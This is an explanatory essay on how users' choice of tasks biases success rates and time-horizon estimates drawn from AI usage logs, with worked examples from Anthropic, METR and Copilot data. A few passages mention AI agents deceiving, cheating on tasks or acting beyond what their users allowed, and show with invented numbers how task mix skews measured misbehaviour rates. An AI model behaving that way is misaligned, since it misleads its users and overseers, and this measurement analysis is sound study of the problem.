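# How users' choice of tasks shapes the success and failure rates seen in AI usage data

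## Why usage data show only the tasks people chose to bring

Usage data record what people ask an AI system to do in ordinary use. The companies that run the systems hold these records, and researchers usually study them as totals by category, such as the number of conversations about debugging or coursework and the success rate for each. These figures depend on the users as well as the system, because a record exists only when someone decides to give the system a task. The success rate on those tasks can differ a good deal from the rate on all the tasks people could have given it.

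Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, publishes one large collection of this kind. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai, the chat product, and one million records from the API, which companies use to connect their own software to Claude. All came from the week of November 13 to 20, 2025. The team sorted them by O*NET task, an entry in the US government's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. Claude then answered set questions about each transcript, including whether the task had succeeded, and it answered yes for 67% of the Claude.ai conversations. The team compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and claims only that Claude's answers point in the right direction.

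That 67% is an observed success rate, meaning the share of brought tasks that a study's human or machine judge counts as successful. Brought tasks are the ones people give the system, so only these appear in usage data. Potential tasks are all the tasks people could give it, whether or not they do. The task mix is the share of each kind of task among the brought ones.

A benchmark, unlike usage data, gives every system the same list of tasks, called a fixed task set. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses one to compute a system's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human if the system is to complete it half the time. Appel and colleagues computed a similar figure, the effective time horizon (their term is "effective task horizon"), from the tasks that users brought. The researchers' choice of tasks slants a fixed task set too, but the slant is the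 same for every system.

The distinction also matters for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as a coding agent that edits files and runs tests. People worry about agents misbehaving as well as failing. The misbehavior rate is the share of sessions in which the system deceives, cheats on the task or acts beyond what its user or operator allowed. When measured in everyday sessions, this rate depends on the mix of tasks, just as a success rate does.

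### How a user decides

Users start from an expected competence, a belief, before trying, about how likely the system is to do a given task well. They set it against what a success would be worth and what asking would cost, and the decision that comes out is task selection. (Appel and colleagues name much the same ingredients when they caution that their users choose what to bring.)

Write *q* for expected competence, *B* for the benefit if the system succeeds, and *C* for the cost of setting the task up and checking the result. The user brings the task when

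$$q \times B > C.$$

If the user could do the task alone, *B* is the working time that a success saves. After a failure, the user does the work anyway and has lost *C*. If the user could not do the task alone, *B* is the whole value of having it done.

For example, if a report takes an hour to write by hand and ten minutes to explain to the system and check afterwards, bringing it saves time on average whenever *q* is above 10/60, about 17%. If an email takes three minutes to write and two to explain and check, bringing it saves time only when *q* is above 67%. A user who follows the rule will therefore bring the report at a 25% chance of success but write the email by hand at 50%. So people bring some tasks they expect to fail, because the possible saving is large, and keep back many that the system would have done well.

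Few people make this calculation. They go by habit, what a colleague told them, or a recent failure. The rule still helps separate the reasons a task may be missing from usage data. Users may have expected the system to fail, seen little to gain, or known that checking the answer would take as long as doing the task themselves. Only the first reason concerns the system's competence, and it is a belief that can be wrong and that changes when a better model comes out.

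### The bias as a covariance

Let *s(x)* be the chance that the user brings potential task *x*, and *p(x)* the chance that the system succeeds on it. Across all potential tasks, users bring Σ*s(x)* of them on average, and the system succeeds on Σ*s(x)p(x)* of those. The observed success rate, over the long run, is the ratio:

$$\text{observed success} = \frac{\sum s(x)\,p(x)}{\sum s(x)} = \frac{\text{mean}(s \cdot p)}{\text{mean}(s)}.$$

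The quantity of interest is mean(*p*), the average success over all potential tasks. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so mean(*s·p*) equals mean(*s*) × mean(*p*) + Cov(*s*, *p*). Substituting this and subtracting mean(*p*) leaves

$$\text{observed success} - \text{mean}(p) = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, p)}{\text{mean}(s)}.$$

If people are more likely to bring tasks on which the system is more likely to succeed, the covariance is positive and the observed success rate is too high. If they lean toward tasks on which it tends to fail, the covariance is negative and the observed rate is too low.

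Survey statisticians know this formula well, with people in place of tasks and willingness to answer in place of *s(x)*. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit it to work that Jelke Bethlehem published in 1988 and 2009. In *Working with Response Probabilities* (2020), Bethlehem writes the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. This makes it easy to see that the bias vanishes when *s* and *p* are uncorrelated or when *s* is the same for every task. His version is approximate because the number of people who answer varies by chance. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives an identity that holds exactly for any one data set, replacing the probability with a 1 for each recorded case and a 0 for each missing one.

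Selectivity alone therefore doesn't bias the observed success rate. Users could leave out nine in ten potential tasks, and the rate would still be right on average if their choices were unrelated to where the system succeeds. That would require two conditions, both of which seem unlikely: users' beliefs would have to be useless as predictions, and the benefits and costs in the selection rule would have to be unrelated to difficulty.

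A bigger log does not help. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets out a breakdown of the error that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

Here *N* is the number of potential cases, *n* the number recorded, σ the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ the correlation between the outcome and whether a case is recorded. Suppose the true success rate is 60%, which makes σ about 0.49, and people bring one potential task in a hundred. A correlation of 0.02, too faint to see on a graph, then gives an error of 0.02 × 9.95 × 0.49, or just under ten percentage points. The error is the same for a thousand conversations as for a million, because the number of conversations matters only through the fraction *n/N*. Nobody can compute ρ from the log, because the log contains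 only recorded cases.

Bethlehem's example is a 2006 Dutch web survey that about 170,000 people, or 1.3% of the country's adults, chose to fill in. He calculated that its largest possible bias was more than ten times that of a conventional random-sample survey with a 60% response rate. This is a worst case, and the error for a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 100 percentage points, but the comparison shows that even a very large sample does little to limit bias when people choose whether to take part.

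Nothing in the derivation requires *p* to stand for success. Let *m(x)* be the chance that the system misbehaves in a session on task *x*, and the same steps give

$$\text{observed misbehavior} - \text{mean}(m) = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, m)}{\text{mean}(s)}.$$

If misbehavior is more common on hard tasks, users who avoid them will make the system look more capable and better behaved than it would be across all potential tasks.

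### A hundred invented tasks

In this invented example, a group of people has 100 tasks they could bring to an AI system. The system succeeds on 90% of the 40 easy tasks, 60% of the 30 medium ones, and 20% of the 30 hard ones, for an average of 60% across all 100. The table shows which tasks appear in the usage data if the people are cautious, and which appear if they mainly want help with tasks they cannot do alone.

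| Class of task | Potential tasks | Success rate | Cautious users bring | Help-seekers bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 90% | 36 | 8 |
| Medium | 30 | 60% | 15 | 18 |
| Hard | 30 | 20% | 3 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 60% | 54 | 50 |
| Observed success rate | | | 78% | 46% |

Cautious users bring 54 tasks, of which 32.4 + 9 + 0.6 = 42 succeed on average, a success rate of 78%. The formula gives the same result. For these users, *s* is 0.9 for easy tasks, 0.5 for medium and 0.1 for hard, with a mean of 0.54. The covariance is 0.42 − 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.096, and dividing it by 0.54 gives 0.178, the 18-point gap between 78% and 60%.

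The help-seekers might be experienced professionals who can finish an easy task faster than they can describe it. For them, *B* is near zero for easy tasks and very large for hard ones. They bring 50 tasks and see 22.8 successes, or 46%. The covariance is now 0.228 − 0.50 × 0.60 = −0.072, and the observed rate is 14 points below the true rate. The two observed rates differ by 32 points, even though the system and the potential tasks are the same.

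Task choice changes the measured misbehavior rate by a larger factor. Suppose the system never misbehaves on easy tasks, but does so in 1% of sessions on medium tasks and 5% on hard ones. The average over all 100 potential tasks is then 1.8%. The rate is 0.6% in the cautious users' sessions and 2.8% in the help-seekers', nearly five times as high, even though both groups use the same system.

Knowing that users choose which tasks to bring is not enough to determine whether the observed rates are too high or too low. That requires evidence, in each case, about who the users are and which tasks they keep back. A rate can even be nearly right by accident. With both groups in one log, the observed rate is 62% because two large biases happen to cancel. Real logs surely mix such people. Claude estimated that the users in Appel and colleagues' Claude.ai sample could have done 88% of their tasks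 without help, so pure help-seekers seem to be a minority there. The direction of the bias is still uncertain, because a person may well be able to do a task alone and still find it the most tiresome of the week.

### What can be recovered

The usual correction is to weight the success rate within each class by the class's share of potential tasks instead of its share of brought tasks. For the cautious users this gives 0.40 × 90% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.30 × 20% = 60%, which is the right answer, and the help-seekers' data also give 60%. Survey statisticians call this method poststratification. A closely related method, inverse propensity weighting, counts each case 1/*s* times, so each of the three hard tasks that cautious users bring counts as ten. *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys* describes both as common ways to compensate for people who do not answer.

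Reweighting requires the shares of potential tasks in each class (40, 30 and 30), which a log does not contain. They have to come from elsewhere, such as a survey of what people do at work. Reweighting also assumes that, within a class, the tasks users bring are like the ones they keep back, which is a strong assumption. Suppose that cautious users can tell which medium tasks will probably work. The 15 they bring succeed 80% of the time and the 15 they keep back would have succeeded 40% of the time, so the class average is still 60%. Likewise, the three hard tasks they bring succeed 60% of the time, while the average for all hard tasks stays at 20%. The observed success rate is now 86%. Reweighting lowers it to 78%, but the true rate across all potential tasks is still 60%, and the analyst has no way to notice the remaining error.

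O*NET tasks are broad enough that users can choose which work to bring to an AI even within a single task. Appel and colleagues point out that a "debugging" task may mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase. If a user brings the small fix to the AI and does the larger job without it, sorting the data by O*NET task will not reveal that choice.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released the defendant, and the judge may have relied on information that was never recorded. Their method, contraction, uses differences between decision-makers, since a lenient judge's record contains outcomes for defendants whom a strict judge would have held. The counterpart in usage data would be a user who brings nearly every task,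 so that the record comes close to the full set of potential tasks. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the problem in AI evaluation, where evaluators must judge a new system on data collected under the human decisions that the system is supposed to improve.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard adjustments often fail here even if the analyst sees everything the decision-maker saw. This can happen with the hundred tasks, for example, if cautious users bring no hard ones, because the analyst then has no success rate for that class to reweight. The easy and medium classes contribute 54 percentage points to the average and the hard class could add anything from 0 to 30, so the overall success rate could be anywhere from 54% to 84%.

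Another approach is to model the selection itself. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed that selection biases a regression in the same way as omitting an explanatory variable, and gave a simple way to estimate the missing variable and include it. He applied the method to women's labor supply, where researchers observe wages only for women who have jobs. The method first estimates each woman's chance of working, which requires some information on women who don't work. A log of AI use doesn't include the tasks people considered and then did by hand, so it can't be used on its own to estimate *s(x)*. A survey or an experiment that records those tasks could provide the missing information.

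Average success can also be bounded without assuming anything about how users choose which tasks to bring. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) showed that useful bounds exist for any quantity with a known minimum and maximum, however the selection works. The lower bound comes from filling in the lowest possible value for every missing case, and the upper bound from filling in the highest. The cautious users did not bring 46 of their 100 tasks. If the system would have failed on all 46, average success is 42%; if it would have succeeded on all of them, it is 88%. The data are consistent with anything in between. The interval is 46 points wide because 46% of the tasks were not brought.

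Manski's example came from a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 homeless men in December 1985 and could find only 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The share with a home was 33% among the men they found, but somewhere between 20% and 59% among all 106, depending on how many of the other 42 had one.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this situation partial identification, meaning that more than one value of the quantity is compatible with the data. The book notes that the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very wide. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski instead defends wide bounds, arguing that an exact figure based on an indefensible assumption is worth less than an interval that reflects the real uncertainty.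 He also argues that researchers should show how much each added assumption narrows the interval.

Assumptions narrow the interval, but they can also mislead. Suppose an analyst assumes only that the tasks users didn't bring would have gone no better than the ones they did. For the cautious users, the upper limit drops from 88% to the observed 78%, and the new interval of 42% to 78% still contains the true rate of 60%. For the help-seekers, the same assumption lowers the upper limit from 73% to 46%, and the new interval of 23% to 46% excludes the true rate.

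For rare events, the bounds are too wide to be much use. In the misbehavior example, the cautious users' data are compatible with any average from 0.3% to 46.3%. The problem is worse for real usage data, because the width of the bounds depends on the share of potential tasks that people brought, and logs don't record that share. If that share were one in ten for the Claude.ai sample, the observed 67% would be compatible with any average from 7% to 97%, even if all of Claude's verdicts were correct.

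## The nineteen-hour estimate in Anthropic's January 2026 report

In their report for Anthropic, Appel and colleagues (2026) estimate that Claude can complete 3.5-hour tasks half the time in API use, and tasks of about 19 hours half the time on Claude.ai. METR had estimated about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same period, using a fixed set of tasks. Appel's team named task selection as a fundamental difference between its figures and METR's. Several other differences could produce a gap this large, and the published figures aren't enough to separate most of them.

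### From transcripts to 19 hours

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a competent professional would have needed to do it without AI. The estimates averaged 3.1 hours on Claude.ai and 1.7 hours on the API, and the success rates were 67% and 49%, respectively. Nobody timed the work or asked users whether they got what they wanted. The team's comparison with a human researcher used only Claude.ai transcripts on which users had sent feedback, and its check of the API judgments used internal and synthetic data. Anthropic doesn't break the results down by model, so other Claude models may have handled some of the conversations.

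The team averaged success and length within each O*NET task that had at least 100 conversations, then fitted a straight line through the averages. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and the team got the 19-hour figure by extending the line beyond the data to where it would reach 50%.

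The API line is above 50% success at every length below 3.5 hours, yet the average API record had a length of 1.7 hours and a success rate of 49%. This is probably because the line gives common and rare O*NET tasks similar weight, while ten tasks, led by correcting software errors, make up 32% of the API records. If Claude does worse on the common tasks, the average record will fall below the line.

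### METR's two hours

METR finds out how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software. A model then attempts every task alone, using tools. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in 2025.

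Anthropic quoted figures of about 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out after the sampled week. METR has since revised its task set. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and METR's correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Both changes are small compared with the gap between 2 hours and 19 hours.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR therefore could not reliably confirm a 19-hour horizon for any model today.

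### What could produce the gap

Task selection could account for the whole Claude.ai estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude would succeed on 70% of all the one-hour tasks people have and 30% of all the ten-hour ones. A straight line through these rates crosses 50% at 5.5 hours. Now suppose people bring Claude nearly all the one-hour tasks but only the most promising quarter of the ten-hour ones. Claude succeeds on 60% of that quarter and would have succeeded on 20% of the rest, so the average for all ten-hour tasks is still 30%. But the line in the usage data runs from 70% at one hour to 60% at ten hours, and it crosses 50% at 19 hours.

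This only works if people are choosier about long tasks than short ones, and the selection rule gives some reason to expect the opposite. A long task can be worth bringing at a lower chance of success, as with the hour-long report and the three-minute email. If users behave that way, the observed line may be too steep and 19 hours too low. Anthropic's only example is the opposite case, in which the estimate is too high.

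Anthropic's report suggests that the decline on Claude.ai may be slow because users split long tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way. A person who spends an afternoon steering Claude through a ten-hour job contributes to its success, whereas the models METR tests get no such help. The 19-hour estimate would then be a useful measure of what users and Claude can do together, while METR measures what models can do alone.

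The API records have nearly the opposite problem. Each contains one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, with no link to the exchanges before or after. A response that completes one step of a large job may look like a failure because the job is unfinished. Claude may also estimate the human time from that step alone, which would make the task look shorter than it was. The first error lowers the success rate and the second moves the record left on the plot, so their combined effect on the 3.5-hour figure is hard to guess.

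Small errors in Claude's grading would change the estimates a good deal. Between the short and long tasks, the API line falls by roughly three percentage points per hour. If Claude's grading overstated success by five points at every length, the corrected line would cross 50% at about 2 hours, the same as METR's figure. Grading errors less easily explain the gap between the Claude.ai estimate and METR's. If the Claude.ai line passes near the average conversation, at 3.1 hours and 67%, it falls by about 1.1 points per hour. Correcting a five-point overstatement would then lower the estimate from 19 hours to 14, and lowering it to 2 hours would require a correction of about 18 points. Errors in the time estimates would change the crossing points proportionally. If Claude's estimates of human time were all twice the true values, the true crossing points would be 1.75 hours for the API and 9.5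 hours for Claude.ai.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, provides some evidence on AI grading. It used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether Copilot completed each user's task, and compared the verdicts with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The correlation between the two was 0.83 when conversations were grouped by what the user wanted to do and averaged within each group, but only 0.28 for single conversations. An AI judge may therefore be good enough to rank kinds of work. But the correlation would be just as high if the judge overstated every success rate by five percentage points, and that error would shift the point where the success rate crosses 50%.

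Averaging by O*NET task hides differences in length between the jobs grouped under each task. For example, if 80% of a task's conversations concern one-hour jobs with a 75% success rate, and 20% concern 21-hour jobs with a 10% success rate, the average length is five hours and the average success rate is 62%. The plot then shows a five-hour task that usually succeeds, even though none of the jobs took five hours and the 21-hour jobs failed 90% of the time.

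The straight line is the weakest part of the 19-hour figure. The slope just estimated gives about 69% success at one hour and 65% at five. A curve of METR's kind through those two points would not fall to 50% until roughly 800 hours, though nothing suggests that Claude could do an 800-hour task. Two reasonable curves can agree closely over the first five hours and still differ by a factor of forty in the task length at which success falls to 50%.

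Each of these causes would need its own test.

| Possible cause | What would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Task selection | Draw tasks at random from people's work and have them use Claude on all of them |
| Splitting and correcting | Give the same tasks to users allowed one message and to users allowed many |
| Claude's grading | Have people grade and time a random sample of tasks |
| Single-exchange records | Link API records into whole sessions |
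| Averaging by O*NET task | Refit the line to single conversations |
| Extending the line | Report success only at lengths that occur in the data |

The published results allow only the last of these. Anthropic could refit the line to single conversations with data it already has. Selection and splitting are the hardest to separate because users also choose when to iterate. Anthropic classified 32% of Claude.ai conversations as "directive", meaning that the user handed over a task with little back-and-forth. Any difference between these and the more collaborative conversations could reflect selection as well as splitting, because people may hand over the tasks they expect to go smoothly and stay involved in the ones they doubt.

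Software development requests on Claude.ai had an average estimated length of 3.3 hours and succeeded 61% of the time, while METR's curve for Sonnet 4.5 crosses 50% at 2 hours. This comparison doesn't rely on the extrapolation, and its gap looks far smaller than the one between 19 hours and 2 hours. The gap could be smaller still, because an average of 3.3 hours could come from many half-hour requests and a few very long ones.

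### Why a better model may not improve the plot

A model that is better at a fixed set of tasks scores higher on them. Anthropic warns that a better model may not score higher in the report's plot, because users may respond to a new model by bringing harder versions of the same O*NET tasks.

Suppose that 80% of users' debugging requests are small fixes and 20% are large ones, and that the old model succeeds on 90% of the small fixes and 30% of the large ones. Its observed success rate is 78%. A new model succeeds on 95% of the small fixes and 60% of the large ones, so its rate would be 88% if the mix of requests stayed the same. But users trust the new model with more, and large fixes rise to 60% of requests. The observed rate falls to 74%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of fixes.

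Whether this hides the improvement in the time-horizon plot depends on how the new requests are harder. If they would take a professional longer, Claude's time estimates should rise, the debugging point should move to the right, and the estimated horizon may well increase. If they take just as long but involve vaguer instructions or messier code, the point simply drops. The plot allows for difficulty only so far as it shows up as time. (The changes in what people brought between Anthropic's reports are a separate matter, treated later.)

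### Success rates in more educated countries

The report uses the same idea to explain a pattern across countries. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's prompts. Countries with higher averages had lower success rates, and the report suggests that educated populations may attempt harder tasks. US states with higher averages had higher success rates, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant after controlling for income, type of use and other measures.

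The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The schooling measure describes the prompts people chose to bring, so it can't show how educated the users are. Harder prompts also seem to lower success only a little. On Claude.ai, tasks whose prompts needed less than a high-school education succeeded 70% of the time, against 66% for college-level ones. If that difference holds within countries, replacing every simple prompt with a college-level one would lower a country's success rate by about four percentage points. Harder prompts don't seem to mean longer tasks here either, since countries that use Claude more per person tend to have prompts that require more schooling but tasks that are shorter.

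The reversal between countries and states is also a reason to interpret the time-horizon plot cautiously. The plot, like the country and state comparisons, relates group averages, and such relationships can change direction when the groups change.

### The share of a job that Claude can do

Anthropic had previously counted an O*NET task as covered if it appeared in the usage data at all. Across its reports combined, 49% of jobs had Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in earlier work. This combined figure cannot fall as reports are added, since a task stays covered once it has appeared.

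The January report adds a measure called effective AI coverage, the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully. If *w* is a task's share of the worker's time and *p* its observed success rate, then

$$\text{effective coverage} = \sum_{\text{covered tasks}} w \times p.$$

This changes which jobs stand out. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in the data, but one of them, reading and entering data from source documents, fills most of their day and has a high success rate. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but their effective coverage is lower than that suggests because hands-on laboratory work takes so much of their time.

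Selection pushes this measure both up and down. Suppose a worker spends 50% of the day on a task that people bring to Claude, 30% on a task that nobody brings, and 20% on physical work. Claude succeeds on 70% of the cases people bring from the first task, but would succeed on only 50% of all its cases. It would also succeed on 40% of the second task if anyone asked. The formula gives 50% × 70% = 35%, while the true figure is 25% + 12% = 37%. The two errors nearly cancel here, but with other numbers the measure could be far too high or too low. Multiplying by the success rate corrects for failures that users saw, but it counts every task that nobody brings as having a success rate of zero.

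The people asking may not be workers in those occupations either. The team classed only 46% of Claude.ai conversations as work. Radiologists rank high on effective coverage because Claude often succeeds at interpreting diagnostic images and preparing reports, but some of those conversations may come from patients or students, whose questions are probably easier than a radiologist's. Samples for rare tasks can also be as small as 15 conversations, the team's minimum, and a 67% success rate from a sample that size has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

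Tomlinson and colleagues argue that usage data alone can't show how much of the workforce AI affects, because the answer depends on how often an activity must appear before it counts. In their data, the share of workers with at least half their work covered is close to zero if an activity must make up at least 1% of use, and close to 100% if the threshold is 0.01%. The same caution applies to the 49% figure. Tomlinson and colleagues prefer to rank occupations, since the ranking barely changes with the threshold.

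### From 1.8 points of growth to 1.2 or 1.0

The second calculation covers the whole US economy. The report measured the saving on each O*NET task as the logarithm of the ratio of human time without AI to human time with it. It then weighted these savings by the tasks' share of wages and spread the total over ten years. Assuming every task succeeded, both the Claude.ai and the API data gave an extra 1.8 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year. Multiplying each task's saving by its success rate reduced the figure to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API.

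If selection makes the success rates too high, even the reduced figures are too high, but the error is easy to bound. The Claude.ai reduction is about the same as multiplying 1.8 by the overall success rate of 67%, so every ten points of error in that rate changes the growth estimate by about 0.18 points. If the true success rate were 50%, the estimate would be about 0.9.

The team's justification for the adjustment is harder to accept. It points out in a note that some parts of a task may suit AI better than others. If workers use AI only on the sub-tasks where it is effective, the team argues, scaling the saving by the success rate captures how much of the task they hand over. But workers who chose that well would see almost no failures, so the observed success rate would be near 100% even if they handed over only a small part of the task. The success rate can stand in for the suitable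 share of the work only if people bring sub-tasks to Claude without much regard to whether it can do them, which is the opposite of what the team assumes.

Selection also affects the time savings, and the success adjustment doesn't correct for that. People have most reason to bring Claude the cases in which it saves them a lot of time. On Claude.ai, the estimated speedup was ninefold for prompts at a high-school level and twelvefold for prompts at a college level. The calculation applies such speedups to all the paid time that workers spend on the O*NET task. If half of that time goes to cases that users never bring to Claude because AI saves nothing on them, the task's true contribution is half as large as calculated.

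Which tasks are included matters more than any of this. The 1.8 figure comes from O*NET tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample of a million, and the team assigned no gain to the others. The team chose that cutoff because it reproduces an earlier estimate from a smaller sample. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would raise the figure to roughly 5 points a year. Counting tasks that users rarely bring to Claude therefore nearly triples the estimate, while adjusting for failure reduces it by a third to a half. A task may be rare in the records because Claude does it badly, because few people have thought to bring it, or because few people do it at all, and the records don't show which.

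Anthropic also varies its assumption about how easily workers can shift time between tasks. If the slow tasks in a job hold up the fast ones, the gain drops to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, and adjusting for success lowers it to 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. If workers can specialize in what AI speeds up most, the unadjusted gain rises to between 2.2 and 2.6.

### Whether Copilot users bring what Copilot completes

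If people mainly bring tasks that a system does well, the most common kinds of work should have high completion rates. The Copilot study allows a rough check of this. Tomlinson and colleagues sorted about 100,000 US conversations from January to September 2024 into 332 work activities, which are broader than O*NET tasks and apply across occupations. GPT-4o-mini judged whether Copilot completed each task, counting partial completion as failure.

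The most common goals, gathering information and writing, were also among the best completed. Across all activities, though, the best predictor of use was scope, meaning how often a conversation showed Copilot to be capable of at least a moderate part of the activity. Scope had a correlation of 0.64 with the logarithm of an activity's share of use, higher than for either completion or thumbs ratings. In the selection rule, scope is closer to the benefit of success than to its probability. These users seem to have chosen activities where Copilot could help with a lot of the work, even if it completed other activities more reliably.

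The figures by occupation look stranger. In these figures, coverage is the share of an occupation's work that falls under activities making up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. Completion is the average completion rate for the occupation's activities, regardless of who was asking.

| Occupation group | Coverage | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 64% | 86% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports, media | 59% | 80% |
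| Sales | 56% | 89% |
| Legal | 33% | 89% |
| Construction and extraction | 16% | 92% |
| Building and grounds cleaning, maintenance | 15% | 94% |

Over all 22 groups in the study, counting each group once, the correlation between coverage and completion is about −0.7. The differences in completion are small, and individual occupations suggest that the correlation reflects which tasks people leave out, rather than a tendency to bring more of the work that Copilot completes less often. Mathematicians have coverage of 91% and completion of 74%, while roofers have coverage of 2% and completion of 94%. Roofing has the higher completion rate because people leave out almost everything Copilot would fail at. Copilot can't lay shingles, and presumably nobody asks it to, so the few conversations that match a roofer's activities are probably questions that a paragraph of text can answer.

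## The work that users keep for themselves

Users have an obvious reason not to ask Copilot to lay shingles, but their reasons for keeping some office work to themselves are less clear and can't be determined from usage logs alone. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 compared usage data with other sources. The June study surveyed Claude users about how much of their work AI could do, and the November study compared researchers' sessions with an estimate of how researchers spend their time. Both found large differences between the work people have and the work they bring to AI. Only some of the possible reasons for such differences would bias success rates.

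### What people believe AI could do

Economists call the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, or already does, the job's exposure. Anthropic's June report compares three versions of this measure. Two of them are observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude, and theoretical exposure, the share that a large language model could do in principle. Anthropic took theoretical exposure from an existing measure. The rubric in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) shows how such measures work. Under this rubric, a task is directly exposed if a 2026 chatbot could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Tasks that would need extra software built on top of the chatbot get a separate label.

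Reported exposure comes from the survey, in which Anthropic asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today. They chose one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". Their answers reflect what they expect AI can do, since the question covers tasks they have never tried with AI as well as those they bring to it.

Anthropic launched the survey in April 2026 with a random sample of Claude users and linked their answers to up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, leaving a linked sample of about 9,700 people. That sample therefore misses people who keep nearly all their work for themselves.

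According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about 33% of respondents said AI can already handle 30% to 60% of their work, about 14% said 60% to 90%, and around 4% chose the top band. The headline is too strong because it counts everyone in the 30% to 60% band as having answered half or more. Only about 18% chose a band entirely above half.

Occupations with higher observed or theoretical exposure also have higher reported exposure, but reported exposure is systematically higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. Anthropic suggests that it exceeds observed exposure partly because few people do every task in their occupation. For example, if people use Claude for six of an occupation's 20 tasks, observed exposure is 30%. A worker who does only eight of the 20 tasks, including five of those six, could correctly report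 63%. Anthropic adds that the survey disproportionately reached heavy AI users.

Observed exposure also measures use, while the survey asked what AI can do. A person may think AI could write the weekly status email and still write it themselves. Anthropic blurs this difference when it concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for". Respondents may also have had other companies' systems in mind, whereas observed exposure covers only Claude. However, the survey asked about tasks AI could do entirely on its own, which should lower its figures relative to observed exposure, where a task can count when a person and Claude do it together.

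Some of the gap may therefore be work that people expect AI to do well but still do themselves. If their expectations are roughly right, which experiments can test, the observed success rate is too low because it leaves out this work. The survey can't show how much of this work there is, because respondents gave one figure for the whole job and didn't say which tasks they bring to AI.

### Managers and delegators

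Managers made up 23% of respondents and 7% of US employment, but management tasks accounted for 4% of sessions. If managers also accounted for 23% of sessions, at most 17% of their sessions could have involved management tasks. Anthropic says the gap is consistent with managers using Claude for other tasks, and notes that many respondents named judgment and management as capabilities AI lacks.

The gap probably overstates how much management work people keep for themselves. Respondents named their own occupation, but Anthropic assigns each session to the occupation that typically does the task. If a manager drafts a press release with Claude, the session may count as public relations work. Managers may also be more willing than other users to answer a survey, or may have fewer sessions each.

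Respondents' views on AI's limits are only indirect evidence about why they keep some work for themselves, because someone can believe that AI will never manage a team and still ask Claude how to word a difficult performance review. Anthropic asked what tasks AI would never be able to do, and why. Respondents most often said that AI lacks the judgment, awareness of context and situational reasoning that the work requires. People with at least 15 years of experience were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people, and their reported exposure was about ten percentage points lower than that of people in their first year of work.

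A complaint about missing context may also be more about the effort of supplying it than about Claude's ability. Claude might give good advice on a staffing dispute if the manager first wrote out ten pages of history, but few managers would do that. In the selection rule, this is a high *C* rather than a low *q*.

The survey also found that people with a larger share of automated conversations, which Anthropic defines as those where the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no input, reported higher exposure. Anthropic suggests that people who hand over whole tasks may learn from the results what AI can do, or that people who already believe AI can do their work may be more willing to hand it over.

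If delegators learn which tasks fail, they can stop bringing them, and their observed success rate will rise even if the system stays the same. If they instead delegate because they were confident from the start, they may bring promising and unpromising tasks alike, so their sessions would more closely resemble the full set of potential tasks.

A third possibility is that some people have work that suits AI, which would raise both how much they delegate and their reported exposure. Reported exposure is about ten points lower in high-income countries, and Anthropic considers a similar explanation for this difference, that AI can replace a larger share of workers' daily tasks in poorer countries.

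One round of answers can't distinguish these explanations. Anthropic could encourage a random half of a group to delegate more for a month, then ask everyone again. If the encouraged half reported higher exposure, that would support the learning explanation. But what people learn might still be wrong, because someone who delegates only simple tasks will see mostly successes and may expect too much of AI on harder ones.

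### Researchers' sessions and researchers' time

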